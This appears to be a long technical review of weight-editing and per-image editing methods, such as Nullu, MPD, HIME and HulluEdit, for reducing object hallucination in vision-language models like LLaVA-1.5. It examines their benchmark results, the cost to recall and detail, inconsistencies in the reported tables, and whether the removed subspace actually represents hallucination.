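None of the test photographs should have contributed to the edit. The contrast pairs from LURE use COCO's 2014 training set, and Akl and colleagues say their test photographs come from its 2014 validation set. But both sets contain the same kinds of everyday scenes and the same 80 labelled classes, which are the only ones CHAIR counts. If a fork often appears beside a plate in the training photographs, it will in the validation photographs too, so an edit can do well by weakening the word associations typical of COCO.

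Which model writes the false captions seems to matter little. When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt their pairs with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-3.5, MPD's CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 went from 12.8% to 12.6%. They also found that 500 pairs gave a clear improvement and that using more, up to 5,000, helped further. Both findings come from the same COCO test, so they don't show whether the edit works on other kinds of images.

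Zhu and colleagues also tested Nullu and MPD on other datasets. AMBER has 1,000 images with detailed object labels and is used to measure how often a model's descriptions contain hallucinations. In MMHal-Bench, the model answers questions about images and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, with ratings below 3 counted as hallucinated. The table gives the hallucination rate in each test.

| Test and model | Unedited | Nullu | MPD |
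|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| AMBER, MiniGPT-4 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 45.7% |
| AMBER, mPLUG-Owl2 | 41.8% | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 | 60% | 71% | 58% |
| MMHal-Bench, MiniGPT-4 | 71% | 77% | 79% |
| MMHal-Bench, mPLUG-Owl2 | 65% | 61% | 59% |

Nullu's improvement disappears on AMBER, where none of the three models changes by more than a point. On MMHal-Bench, it makes LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 worse and helps only mPLUG-Owl2. Zhu and colleagues' own method, MPD, also loses most of its advantage on two of the models, which suggests that poor settings for a rival method don't fully explain Nullu's results. Relative to greedy decoding, MPD cuts CHAIR_S by 37% on LLaVA-1.5 and 39% on mPLUG-Owl2, while the cuts on AMBER are 5% and 8%.

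The edits may fit COCO's objects and scenes too closely. Description length could also contribute, if the AMBER test allowed more than 64 tokens. Running AMBER at several token limits would distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test of transfer would leave a whole category, such as kitchen objects, out of the contrast pairs and count how many objects in that category the edited model still hallucinates.

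These results also contain signs of error. Zhu and colleagues write that MPD has the lowest hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench for all three models, but its 79% on MiniGPT-4 is the highest rate of any method they tested on that model. On LLaVA-1.5, MPD has both the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest average rating, which is possible but odd. In the AMBER results, the scores for VCD, a decoding method that compares the image with a distorted copy, seem to have been swapped between MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. As reported, VCD cuts MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate from 69.2% to 46.1% and raises mPLUG-Owl2's from 41.8% to 70.9%.

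The results on HallusionBench, which covers hallucinations other than invented objects, have a similar problem. Nullu raised overall accuracy from 41.5% to 44.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.7% to 36.8% on MiniGPT-4, and MPD did slightly better on both. But Zhu and colleagues report the same scores for each edit on mPLUG-Owl2 as on MiniGPT-4, across all five measures. If these scores were correct, both edits would have lowered mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy by about ten points.

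Results are more favourable on LLaVA-Bench, whose images include memes, paintings and sketches. Yang and colleagues found that Nullu raised GPT-4V's accuracy ratings from 5.89 to 6.53 for LLaVA-1.5, from 4.11 to 5.63 for MiniGPT-4 and from 5.96 to 6.26 for mPLUG-Owl2. Zhu and colleagues found that MPD raised GPT-4V's accuracy ratings by 0.4 to 1.5 points.

Two examples illustrate what such a gain can look like. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on a photograph of a crowded motorway at night. The unedited model described pedestrians who weren't there, some with backpacks. After Nullu's edit, it described only the traffic, the lanes and the headlights. Akl and colleagues used a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving taxi. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 added a washing machine, and the version edited with HIME left it out. In both cases, the removed object often occurs with something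 that is in the image, as expected if the edits weaken the language prior. But the developers selected these examples, so they can't show how reliably an edit transfers.

Huang and colleagues mention medical scans and self-driving cars as areas where hallucination could be dangerous, but they test VCE only with CHAIR and POPE. The same kind of word association may lead a model to invent a pedestrian in a holiday photograph or in a driving system, but an invented finding in a scan would involve objects and vocabulary that the COCO pairs don't contain.

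### One subspace for every image

Two papers from 2026 argue that no fixed subspace can suit every image. *HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, February 2026) objects that static edits such as Nullu can't adapt to each token and risk suppressing real visual evidence. A saved edit weakens the same directions whether or not the image contains a chair, for example.

HulluEdit instead works on the hidden state at the final layer each time the model writes a token. It splits that state into three parts at right angles to one another: a part along the main directions of the image tokens, a part along the main remaining directions of the recent text, and everything else. It keeps the image part unchanged and shrinks the other two, with the text part shrinking most. Suppose the three parts have sizes 3, 2 and 1, and both of the method's strength settings, λ_n and λ_p, are 0.5. The new sizes are

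image: 3

text: 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1

rest: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Because the text part is at right angles to the image part, shrinking one leaves the other unchanged, which Nullu's equations don't guarantee. But this protects only what lies along the image directions that Lin and colleagues keep, 8 of 4,096, so any visual evidence outside those eight shrinks too.

Lin and colleagues claim that HulluEdit consistently outperforms static subspace editing. On POPE's random and popular questions, they compare it with four other methods but not with Nullu, so the two can only be compared indirectly there. HulluEdit raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.4% on random questions and from 82.5% to 87.5% on popular ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, Nullu raised the same model's accuracy from 89.0% to 89.5% on random questions and from 84.6% to 85.4% on popular ones. HulluEdit's gains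 are several times as large, but it started from lower scores, and the two groups may have used different prompts or decoding settings.

In August, *Beyond Global Editing* (Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) raised a related objection. Cheraghian had also worked on HIME, which uses a fixed edit. The new paper argues that invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations involve different directions that overlap only partly, so a single subspace for all of them would correct too little on some images and too much on others.

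Cheraghian and colleagues' method sorts the differences between true and false captions into clusters and finds a small subspace for each. For a new image, it runs the model on the original and on a partly masked copy, then measures how much of the difference between their hidden states lies in each subspace. It then projects the hidden states away from a weighted combination of the subspaces, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. They report consistent improvements across several benchmarks and model families.

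Their argument about correcting too little depends on the rank, which is the number of directions removed. Suppose 90 contrast pairs differ along (1, 0) because of invented objects, and 10 differ along (0, 1) because of wrong colours. Nullu would remove only (1, 0) at rank one, leaving the colour errors, but would remove both directions at rank two. A single subspace can therefore cover several kinds of error if it has enough directions. However, Nullu would then remove the colour direction from every image, including those with no colour errors. On LLaVA-1.5, removing eight directions worked less well than removing four, which fits this concern but doesn't establish it.

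The correction also varies between images even though the subspace is fixed, because the projection changes an output more when that output has a larger component along the chosen directions. But Nullu can't check whether that component reflects something in the image. The per-image methods try to check this, but their signals are imperfect too. Masking part of a picture removes real visual information, as VCE's noise does.

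*Beyond Global Editing* adapts less to individual layers than Nullu does. Cheraghian and colleagues average the caption differences over all the layers they use, then cluster the averages, so every layer shares the same set of subspaces. Nullu finds a separate subspace for each layer. Layers respond differently to editing, so the new method may gain precision across images but lose some across layers.

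### The cost of adapting to each image

Unlike a saved edit, *Beyond Global Editing* needs extra computation for every new image, because it must process a masked copy and combine the subspaces before correcting the answer. These steps add little to the time needed to write a long description, but they could take up most of the time needed to answer a yes/no question.

HulluEdit needs no second run of the model, but it has to update its subspaces at every token. Lin and colleagues estimate that the updates add less than 2% to the work of one transformer layer. That estimate leaves out the two SVDs the method performs for each token. By their own formula, the SVDs take roughly 29 million multiplications with 576 image tokens, 512 stored text tokens and 13 directions in total. A layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 200 million weights, so the extra work is closer to 15% of a layer, or about 0.5%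 of the whole model. The actual delay could be greater, because graphics cards handle SVDs less efficiently than ordinary matrix multiplication.

Decoding methods can make a model much slower at run time. Zhu and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5 on an Nvidia A40 graphics card with a limit of 128 tokens. The unedited model took 3.1 seconds per answer with greedy decoding. With weight edits, it took 3.7 seconds for MPD and 3.9 for Nullu. With decoding methods, it took 6.5 seconds for VCD, 20.1 for HALC and 23.5 for OPERA. The weight edits add no operations, so their extra 0.6 to 0.8 seconds probably comes from beam search.

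If the estimate for HulluEdit is roughly right, speed alone is a weak reason to prefer a fixed edit over it. Convenience is a stronger reason, because any software that runs the original model can load the edited weights, while both per-image methods need code that reads and changes the hidden states as the model runs.

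## What the edits cost in descriptive accuracy and general ability

A model can hallucinate less because it identifies objects more accurately or because it mentions fewer objects of any kind. CHAIR scores improve in both cases. POPE can partly distinguish them because half of its yes/no questions are about objects that are present, and a model that has only become less likely to report objects will start answering "no" to some of those.

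### Fewer false "yes" answers, more real objects denied

Yang and colleagues report Nullu's accuracy, precision and recall on POPE, which are enough to calculate the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The table gives these numbers for the 3,000 adversarial questions. Half of the questions are about objects in the picture, and half are about absent objects that often occur with what is in the picture.

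| Model | False "yes", unedited | False "yes", Nullu | Real objects denied, unedited | Real objects denied, Nullu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 502 | 424 | 159 | 194 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1,302 | 677 | 43 | 322 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 653 | 638 | 164 | 141 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the edit removes about 78 false "yes" answers but makes the model deny the presence of 35 more objects that POPE labels as present. Recall falls from 89.4% to 87.1%, while accuracy rises from 77.97% to 79.40%, a net gain of 43 correct answers. Some of the 35 new denials may be right, since Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" labels were wrong.

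The trade-off is less favourable on the random questions, where the edited LLaVA-1.5 gives 49 fewer false "yes" answers for the same 35 denials of present objects. The trade-off also depends on POPE's even split between present and absent objects. If more than about 58% of the random questions were about present objects, the edited model would get fewer of them right than the original. For the adversarial questions, the break-even point is about 69%.

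A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the change comes from caution. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 internally scores how likely an object is to be in the picture and answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold, and suppose the scores for present and absent objects follow bell curves of equal width. The drop in recall from 89.4% to 87.1% then means the threshold rose by 0.12 standard deviations, from 1.25 to 1.13 below the average score for present objects. Before the edit, the false "yes" rate of 33.5% puts the threshold 0.43 standard deviations above the average for absent objects. Raising it to 0.55 would lower the rate to about 29%, or 439 false "yes" answers.

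Caution alone would therefore remove about 63 of the 78, leaving 15 to be explained by a better ability to tell present objects from absent ones. On the random questions, the same calculation attributes 32 of the 49 to caution. Both estimates assume the bell curves. One could test this directly, without that assumption, by raising the cut-off on the unedited model's probability of "yes" until its recall is also 87.1%, then counting its false "yes" answers. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

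The edit changes MiniGPT-4 far more. Unedited, the model answers "yes" for 97.1% of the present objects and 87% of the adversarial absent ones, so its answers carry little information. The edit lowers recall to 78.5% and raises accuracy from 55.2% to 66.7%. By the bell-curve calculation, nearly nine tenths of the drop in false "yes" answers comes from a general shift toward answering "no", but that shift is an improvement for a model that answered "yes" too often. The edit also does better than making the model deny objects indiscriminately. VCD, the decoding method that uses a distorted image, lowers MiniGPT-4's recall to a similar 77.3% on the random questions but removes only about 105 false "yes" answers, compared with 666 for Nullu.

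Caution can't explain the result for mPLUG-Owl2, because both kinds of error fell. On the adversarial questions, the edited model recognises 23 more real objects and gives 15 fewer false "yes" answers. Its accuracy rises by 1.3 to 1.7 points on each of the three kinds of question. The gain in recall counts as only one measurement, because all three sets contain the same questions about present objects.

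Zhu and colleagues tested both Nullu and MPD, their more selective edit, on POPE, and their MiniGPT-4 results contradict Yang and colleagues'. With Nullu, they report a recall of 98.5% on the random questions, while Yang and colleagues report 78.5%. A misprinted digit is unlikely, since Zhu and colleagues' accuracy and precision fit the higher recall. Their edited model still answers "yes" to almost every question. Nullu lowers its accuracy on the popular questions from 56.6% to 52.7%, and MPD lowers it to 54.0%. The two groups may have used different versions of MiniGPT-4 or different settings, but the large gain Yang and colleagues found evidently isn't guaranteed.

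Zhu and colleagues report that MPD raised LLaVA-1.5's recall on the adversarial questions from 79.4% to 82.3%, but their published accuracy and precision imply that recall fell from about 89% to 86%. Recall can be calculated from those two figures when half the questions are about objects that are present. MPD's gain in accuracy, from 78.0% to 79.6%, would then have come, like Nullu's, from fewer false "yes" answers, partly offset by more denials of objects that were present. On mPLUG-Owl2, MPD improved both precision and recall, as Nullu did.

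### Objects left out of descriptions

A yes/no question forces the model to consider an object, but a model describing an image can leave the object out. For someone who can't see the picture, an omission can matter as much as an invented object, but CHAIR doesn't count omissions.

OPOPE checks which of three real objects per picture a longer description mentions. On the random sampling, recall for LLaVA-1.5 was 64.1% with greedy decoding, 64.2% with beam search and 63.6% with Nullu. Nullu's descriptions therefore missed seven to nine more objects out of 1,500, too few to distinguish from chance. With Nullu, MiniGPT-4 stayed at about 46%, and mPLUG-Owl2 rose from 60.3% to 61.6%. These results are the best available evidence that Nullu doesn't work by making descriptions less detailed. The decoding method HALC did lose content on LLaVA-1.5, with a recall of 60.3%.

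The benefit in the same test was modest. On the adversarial sampling, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned about 18 fewer absent objects with Nullu than with beam search, but also about 9 fewer real ones. On the random sampling, it mentioned about 19 absent objects after the edit, up from 13, but counts this small are only weak evidence of harm.

OPOPE's main F-beta score reflects little of this, because precision has 96% of the weight and recall has 4%. On LLaVA-1.5, HALC had a higher average score than beam search (91.3% against 91.0%), even though it left out more real objects and had lower accuracy.

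Huang and colleagues label a table of results for VCE, the edit based on noisy images, as POPE, but its numbers fit OPOPE. For unedited LLaVA-1.5, the accuracy of 79.2% and precision of 92.7% imply a recall of about 63% and an ordinary F1 of about 75%. The table lists an F1 of 91.1%, which is close to the 91% that OPOPE's F-beta formula gives. If these are OPOPE scores, they imply that VCE left recall within a point of its original value on all three models. The evidence is weak because VCE's scores are again very close to Nullu's, and the rows for two rival methods, OPERA and Woodpecker, are identical in every column.

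The accuracy and precision scores from Zhu and colleagues' own OPOPE test imply that MPD raised recall by about three points on each model, from 46% to 49% on LLaVA-1.5. But the margins of error are hard to believe if all the scores come from one experiment. For precision on LLaVA-1.5, they are ±20.6 points without editing and ±0.05 with MPD. The baseline may come from a different set of tests, in which case the three-point gain is weak evidence that MPD improves recall.

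As with the Qwen models, dividing CHAIR_S by CHAIR_I gives a rough estimate of how many objects the edited models name per caption, which the papers don't tabulate. For LLaVA-1.5, this ratio is about 2.9 both with beam search and after Nullu, and about 3.0 after HIME, the edit that varies its strength by layer. For MiniGPT-4, it is 2.5 with beam search, 2.4 after Nullu and 2.3 after HIME, so HIME may have lowered MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate partly by making it name fewer objects. The ratio can also stay the same while a model names fewer objects, if the edit reduces the average number of hallucinated objects in the captions that contain them.

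### Where recall does fall

Other groups' tests are less favourable to Nullu. *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs* (2025) compared Nullu with a new parameter-editing method on captions. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 had the highest recall, 78.8% with beam search. The new method had 74.2%, the highest of the remedies compared, so Nullu's recall was at least 4.6 points below that of beam search. The loss may appear mainly in longer descriptions, because the unedited captions in one of the paper's tests had an average length of 97, while Yang and colleagues usually capped captions at 64 tokens. But length cannot be the whole explanation, since there was almost no loss on OPOPE, which allowed up to 256 tokens.

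AMBER measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. Zhu and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Unedited | Nullu | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.5% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65.2% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 53.5% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

On MiniGPT-4, Nullu lowered coverage by 7.5 points and slightly raised the hallucination rate, so the edited model described less of what was in the image without being more accurate. MPD lowered coverage by two points on the same model but greatly reduced the hallucination rate. The unedited MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both have higher coverage than their MPD-edited versions, although Zhu and colleagues write that MPD has the highest coverage on all three models.

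Omission also occurs with methods other than weight editing. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that most of the existing methods it compared also lowered coverage on AMBER. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) studied six methods that act while the model runs, and argues that a lower hallucination rate alone is not enough evidence of better visual grounding.

An example from Akl and colleagues shows this kind of omission. Nullu's edit removed a real bed from the description along with an invented chair. Their own method, HIME, removed the invented furniture and kept the bed, but they chose the example to show HIME's advantage.

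One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows a similar loss that they don't discuss. The original model described two large sandwiches on a table, with lettuce, tomatoes and cheese. Yang and colleagues mark only the table as invented. After Nullu's edit, the description drops the table, but it also mentions only one sandwich and no tomatoes. It adds the meat, the restaurant's logo and the black background. Object recall wouldn't register most of these changes, since COCO has a class for sandwiches but none for tomatoes, meat or logos.

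Yang and colleagues liken Nullu to preference training, so preference-trained models are a useful comparison. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that hallucination and recall fell together in all four such models it examined, with recall dropping from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. Longer captions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because 94% to 96% of the additional object mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Comparing captions of equal length would therefore have missed the problem.

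To restore the missing objects, the same study added to each trained model's caption the objects that only the original model had named, and had named with high confidence. For three of the models, recall returned to within a point of the original, and the hallucination rate was still 1.1 to 5.2 points below the original model's. Some of the improvement from preference training therefore did not come from naming fewer objects. Running this test on Nullu, HIME and MPD would show whether the same is true of weight edits much more directly than the scores available now.

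### What BLEU can and cannot detect

Papers on weight edits usually cite BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with human captions, as evidence that the edits preserve caption quality. BLEU can detect gibberish and repetition, which appear in some captions after edits to the attention weights, but it is poor at detecting omissions.

Suppose the human caption is "A dog sleeps on a couch", and the model writes "A dog sleeps on a couch beside a lamp and a window". Six of the model's twelve words match, so the single-word part of BLEU is 50%. If the model leaves out the lamp and the window, it rises to 100%. The longer caption gets the same score whether the lamp and window are real or invented. BLEU does penalise captions that are shorter than the human ones, but human captions in COCO are typically a single short sentence, so a model could cut its description in half and still avoid the penalty.

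Woodpecker, which corrects captions after the model has written them, had the highest BLEU score, 17.05, in Yang and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5. It also had the highest hallucination rate, with invented objects in 23.9% of its captions, more than the unedited model.

Compared with greedy decoding of the original models, BLEU with Nullu went from 15.72 to 15.69 on LLaVA-1.5, from 14.57 to 14.81 on MiniGPT-4, and from 15.01 to 15.45 on mPLUG-Owl2. However, the edited LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 used beam search, and against beam-search baselines their scores fell by 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. The captions are evidently still fluent, but changes this small are weak evidence of anything else.

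The largest relative fall is on Qwen3-VL, where HIME lowered BLEU from 9.81 to 8.89, or about 9%. Akl and colleagues say HIME preserves the Qwen models' knowledge, but this result gives some reason to doubt that. The edited model may have omitted details or described them in different words. The ratio of the two CHAIR scores changes only from 1.8 to 1.7, so a large drop in the number of COCO objects it mentions is unlikely. Unedited Qwen3-VL also scores far below LLaVA-1.5 on BLEU, although it is newer and hallucinates less, which suggests that BLEU here measures similarity to the style of COCO's captions more than quality. On Qwen2-VL, HIME raised BLEU slightly, from 11.16 to 11.30.

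BLEU may also be the source of Zhu and colleagues' prominent claim that MPD keeps 97.4% of general generative ability "as evaluated on LLaVA-Bench and MME". Their LLaVA-Bench scores all rise after the edit, so a figure below 100% is puzzling. But BLEU on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 15.72 to 15.31, which is 97.4% of its original value. If the figure comes from this ratio, it describes one model's word overlap with human captions, not general ability.

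Huang and colleagues report that VCE raised BLEU on all three models, from 16.12 to 17.25 for LLaVA-1.5. In their test of different layers and ranks, the best setting has the same CHAIR_S as in the main results, 15.4%, but its BLEU is 15.9, which is lower than the unedited model's. So it isn't clear whether VCE made captions of COCO photographs more or less like human ones.

### A disagreement about detail

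Two studies that had GPT-4V rate the detail of LLaVA-Bench answers disagree on whether Nullu makes LLaVA-1.5's answers more or less detailed. Yang and colleagues report that Nullu raised the score from 5.02 to 5.59. Akl and colleagues report that Nullu's answers were less detailed than HIME's, which were slightly less detailed than the unedited model's. Yang and colleagues also found increases on MiniGPT-4, from 4.07 to 4.87, and on mPLUG-Owl2, from 4.52 to 4.72. Zhu and colleagues found that MPD raised the detail score on all three models by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

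Both groups used the same 24 images and essentially the same instructions, so the difference may come from how GPT-4V scores answers. It rates two answers together, so one answer's score can depend on the other, and Nullu's answers may have been paired with a different method's in each paper. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4V between the two tests. With so few images, a few ratings can reverse the ranking.

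GPT-4V is also supposed to rate detail separately from accuracy, but it seems to mix the two. In an example from Akl and colleagues, it gave an answer 2 out of 10 for detail because the answer "lacks detailedness due to its inaccuracies". An edit that improves accuracy may therefore raise the detail score without adding detail.

A higher detail score doesn't necessarily mean that the model extracts more from the image, because detail can also come from the language model's memory. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the original model described a tall white building with a round dome. The edited model identified it as the Space Needle in Seattle and added its height, its revolving restaurant and the 1962 World's Fair. This answer is much more informative, and recognising the landmark takes visual skill, but the date of the fair comes from memory.

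### Reading text, counting and reasoning

On MME, Yang and colleagues found that Nullu raised LLaVA-1.5's perception total from 1,246 to 1,331 out of 2,000. All ten tasks improved, but unevenly:

| MME perception tasks | Unedited | Nullu | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 75.8 | 121.7 | 45.8 |
| Posters | 117.2 | 127.6 | 10.3 |
| Existence, count, position and colour together | 557.2 | 573.3 | 16.1 |
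| The other four tasks together | 496.1 | 508.2 | 12.1 |

More than half of the gain comes from reading text, which is surprising for an edit meant to suppress invented objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the edit helps because it weakens the language prior or because it resembles preference training. The starting score suggests a simpler explanation, since unedited LLaVA-1.5 read text no better than chance in this test. It scored 75.8, and random guessing would score 75 by getting half the questions right and both answers right for a quarter of the images. The task also has only 40 questions about 20 images, so six or seven more correct answers could account for the whole gain.

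The baseline is low overall. LLaVA-1.5's developers published a perception score of about 1,511 for the 7B model, 264 points above the unedited score in Yang and colleagues' test and 180 above the edited one. The prompts, decoding or method of reading the answers in that test probably lowered the model's score. The edit recovers about a third of the 264-point gap, perhaps by making the model's answers easier to score. Repeating the test in a setup where the unedited model reaches its published score would show whether Nullu improves perception.

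The reasoning total rose from 321 to 351 out of 800, mostly because code reasoning went from 71.7 to 92.5. That gain is uncertain, since the margins for code reasoning are ±11 before the edit and ±16 after it. The results show no sign that Nullu damages reasoning, but here too the unedited model was near or below chance on three of the four tasks, so its scores had little room to fall.

Akl and colleagues compare HIME with the same unedited scores. Among the four tasks related to hallucination, HIME's largest gain was in counting, from 118.3 to 155.6, while colour fell slightly, from 152.8 to 151.7. Results on the other two models were mixed. MiniGPT-4's average perception score rose by about 13%, though its colour score fell slightly. On mPLUG-Owl2, HIME lowered several perception scores modestly and text translation moderately, but it improved reading, colour and code reasoning, and raised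 the average reasoning score from 82.4 to 87.2.

Zhu and colleagues tested MPD on harder material. On MMMU, which has questions about charts, diagrams and other images from academic subjects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.7% unedited, 35.9% with Nullu and 36.5% with MPD. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with images, the scores were 10.1%, 10.3% and 11.0%. Neither edit lowered either score, but the gains are too small to count as improvements. Huang and colleagues did not test VCE on general ability.

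The clearest loss is on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 6. LLaVA-1.5's average rating fell from 2.26 to 1.61 with Nullu and to 1.57 with MPD. Zhu and colleagues present 1.57 as the highest rating for that model, although it is the lowest. MiniGPT-4's rating fell from 1.61 to 1.32 with Nullu but rose to 1.69 with MPD, and both edits raised mPLUG-Owl2's from 2.00 to about 2.2. If the ratings for LLaVA-1.5 are right, both edits made its answers to open questions markedly worse, a decline that doesn't appear in its yes/no scores on POPE and MME.

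## Whether the removed directions carry hallucination

An edit could lower a model's CHAIR score just by changing how the model phrases its descriptions, so a lower score doesn't show what the deleted directions represented. Yang and colleagues named Nullu's subspace HalluSpace and looked for evidence in LLaVA-1.5-7B that the name fits. They translated the subspace's directions into words, measured how far the edit shifts the model's features along them, and varied the number of directions and layers.

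### The words nearest to each direction

Yang and colleagues compare each removed direction v with the output vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. If o_j is the output vector of word j, then

score_j = o_j · v

and the highest-scoring words serve as a label for v.

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a three-word vocabulary, with output vectors (1, 2) for "nearby", (2, −1) for "fork" and (−1, −1) for "the". The scores are 2.2, 0.4 and −1.4, so v decodes to "nearby".

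The supplement lists seven words for each of the 16 edited layers, counted from zero. Four of the layers give a fair impression:

| Layer | Decoded words |
|---|---|
| 16 | dynamic, either, further, above, background, floor, tables |
| 21 | middle, another, left, bottom, top, left, right |
| 26 | in, position, towards, positions, left, nearby, engaged |
| 31 | closer, close, position, bottom, another, left, top |

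"Position", "left" and "nearby" each appear in nine of the 16 layers, and "background" appears in eight. Of the 112 entries, the only ones that name an object are "tables", in three layers, and "floor", in one.

The lack of words like "fork" and "chair" doesn't count against the method, because the SVD favours whatever most pairs share. But the words that do appear make the subspace look more like a vocabulary for placing things in a scene than a store of commonly invented objects.

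The list is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues say they took the top ten words for each of the four directions, which would make 40 per layer, or 640 in all. The table shows only about a sixth of these. Each row ends in an ellipsis, and the words are not labeled by direction. In a note, they say they censored tokens for readability. In the main paper, they say they selected the most representative results, and they refer readers to the supplement for the complete ones. The missing words could therefore include object names.

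Even a complete list would describe only one end of each direction. SVD leaves the sign of v arbitrary, so −v is equally valid, and in the toy example −v decodes to "the". The projection removes both ends. If one end of a direction decoded to "another" and "nearby" and the other to "only", "single" and "plain", the direction would separate crowded descriptions from sparse ones, but no one could tell that from the first two words alone.

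The decoding also skips the later layers. A component that layer 16 adds to the running vector can reach the output directly, and the decoded words describe that direct effect well. But the 15 later layers also take the component as input and may use it for something else, so the decoded words are more trustworthy for the last layers than for the first edited ones.

### Do the words match the language prior?

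Yang and colleagues connect these words to the language prior with an experiment borrowed from VCD, the decoding method that uses a distorted image. They counted the words in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of clear and distorted images. The model should depend more on its prior when the image is distorted. The words that were frequent in descriptions of distorted images overlapped with the decoded words, and both VCD and Nullu made them less frequent. Yang and colleagues conclude that Nullu weakens the prior by editing the model's weights, much as VCD does during decoding.

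The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because "left", "background" and "in" are common in any long description of a photograph. The useful measure is how much more common they become when the image is distorted. If "nearby" appeared in 40 of 100 descriptions of clear images and 42 of 100 descriptions of distorted ones, we would learn nothing about the prior, but a rise from 10 to 42 would be real evidence. Yang and colleagues picked frequent words from the distorted-image descriptions, then used words from the decoding table to compare frequencies before and after the edit. Comparing only words chosen this way can't show how well the two full lists agree.

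The drop in the frequency of "background" after the edit is also close to what we would expect from the arithmetic. Removing a direction that raises the word's score should make it less common, whether or not that direction is related to false objects.

Such words could still plausibly cause hallucination, because a model that has written "in the background, there is" has to name something. In LLaVA-1.5's description of the dog painting, the invented dining table and person were both in the background, and the second chair was "placed further away". In another example from Yang and colleagues, a painting of a woman, the unedited model added two other people, one on the left and one on the right. After the edit, the model left those people out and described a landscape with water, mountains and a rocky outcrop. It still used the word "background" in that description, so the edit doesn't simply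 ban the decoded words.

On this reading, the directions encourage the model to keep adding objects to its description, and some of those objects are false. Removing the directions should then also make the model miss some real objects, because real objects also appear in backgrounds and on the left. LLaVA-1.5's recall on OPOPE barely changed after the edit, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, at least for the objects that test covers.

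### How GPT-3.5 rewrites a caption

The same words could have come from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the false captions. In the prompts that Zhou and colleagues published, GPT-3.5 first lists three objects likely to appear in the scene. It then receives that list and a list of nouns that MiniGPT-4 was uncertain about when describing the same image. It picks one object from each list and adds both to the caption, changing the format as little as possible.

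One published pair of captions describes a man walking in the rain with a red umbrella. The false caption is identical to the true one except for a sentence added after the first: "Cars driving by with their headlights on contribute to the bustling city atmosphere." This lengthens the caption from 108 words to 121 and changes the hidden states of the 89 words that follow, because each can now attend to the added sentence. The difference between the two captions therefore reflects an extra sentence, an extra object and a longer text, as well as any mismatch with the image.

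A writer adding an object to a finished description would naturally put it nearby, in the background or to the left, or introduce it as another item on the table. If GPT-3.5 did this in thousands of captions, the pairs would differ consistently in words like "nearby", "background" and "another", and the SVD would find that difference whether or not the added objects were false. The umbrella example doesn't support this part of the explanation, since the sentence about the cars contains none of these placing words from the decoded lists. But the LURE pairs are public, so anyone can count how often the words appear in the inserted text. If they are no more common there than in the true captions, this explanation fails.

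Some of the added objects may also be real. GPT-3.5 sees only the caption, not the photograph, so it may add objects that are actually there, such as cars on a busy street. MiniGPT-4's uncertain nouns come from its description of the actual image, so some of those objects are probably real too. To the extent that the added objects are real, the pairs contrast a shorter description with a longer one rather than a true description with a false one.

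When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1 as the caption writer, their edit scored about the same. This doesn't settle whether the removed directions carry hallucination, because both models could tend to place new objects in the background. Cheraghian and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having a strong language model such as GPT-4 write false captions that stay close to the true wording. They argue that because the image is the same in both runs, the difference must come from the change in meaning. Using the same image rules out visual differences, but not differences in wording and length. Their false captions also deliberately include wrong spatial descriptions, so position words among their directions would be hard to interpret.

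To test whether the removed directions represent hallucination or added text, one could use caption pairs in which the second caption adds an object that is in the image, with the same sentence length and form as in the false-object pairs. If both sets of pairs gave nearly the same subspace, that subspace would represent added text. Any direction that appeared only with the false objects would be a much stronger candidate for hallucination.

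### Measuring the edit along its own directions

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the subspace captures what changes when the edit works. They chose 100 images on which Nullu had successfully removed hallucinated objects, and for each image they computed the difference e between the features of the original and edited models. After scaling e to length 1, they projected it onto the four removed directions:

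σ = eV

The length of σ is 1 if the difference lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it lies entirely outside. The baseline is the same measurement on 100 random vectors.

| Layer, counted from one | Original minus edited features | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.269 | 0.023 |
| 21 | 0.279 | 0.026 |
| 26 | 0.283 | 0.025 |
| 31 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 32 | 0.386 | 0.021 |

The differences are more than ten times as long as the random vectors in some layers and about ten times as long in the others. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the subspace contains directions associated with hallucination.

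The random result is what geometry predicts. A random vector of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly over 4,096 dimensions on average, so four of them receive 4/4,096, and

√(4 ÷ 4,096) = 1 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.03

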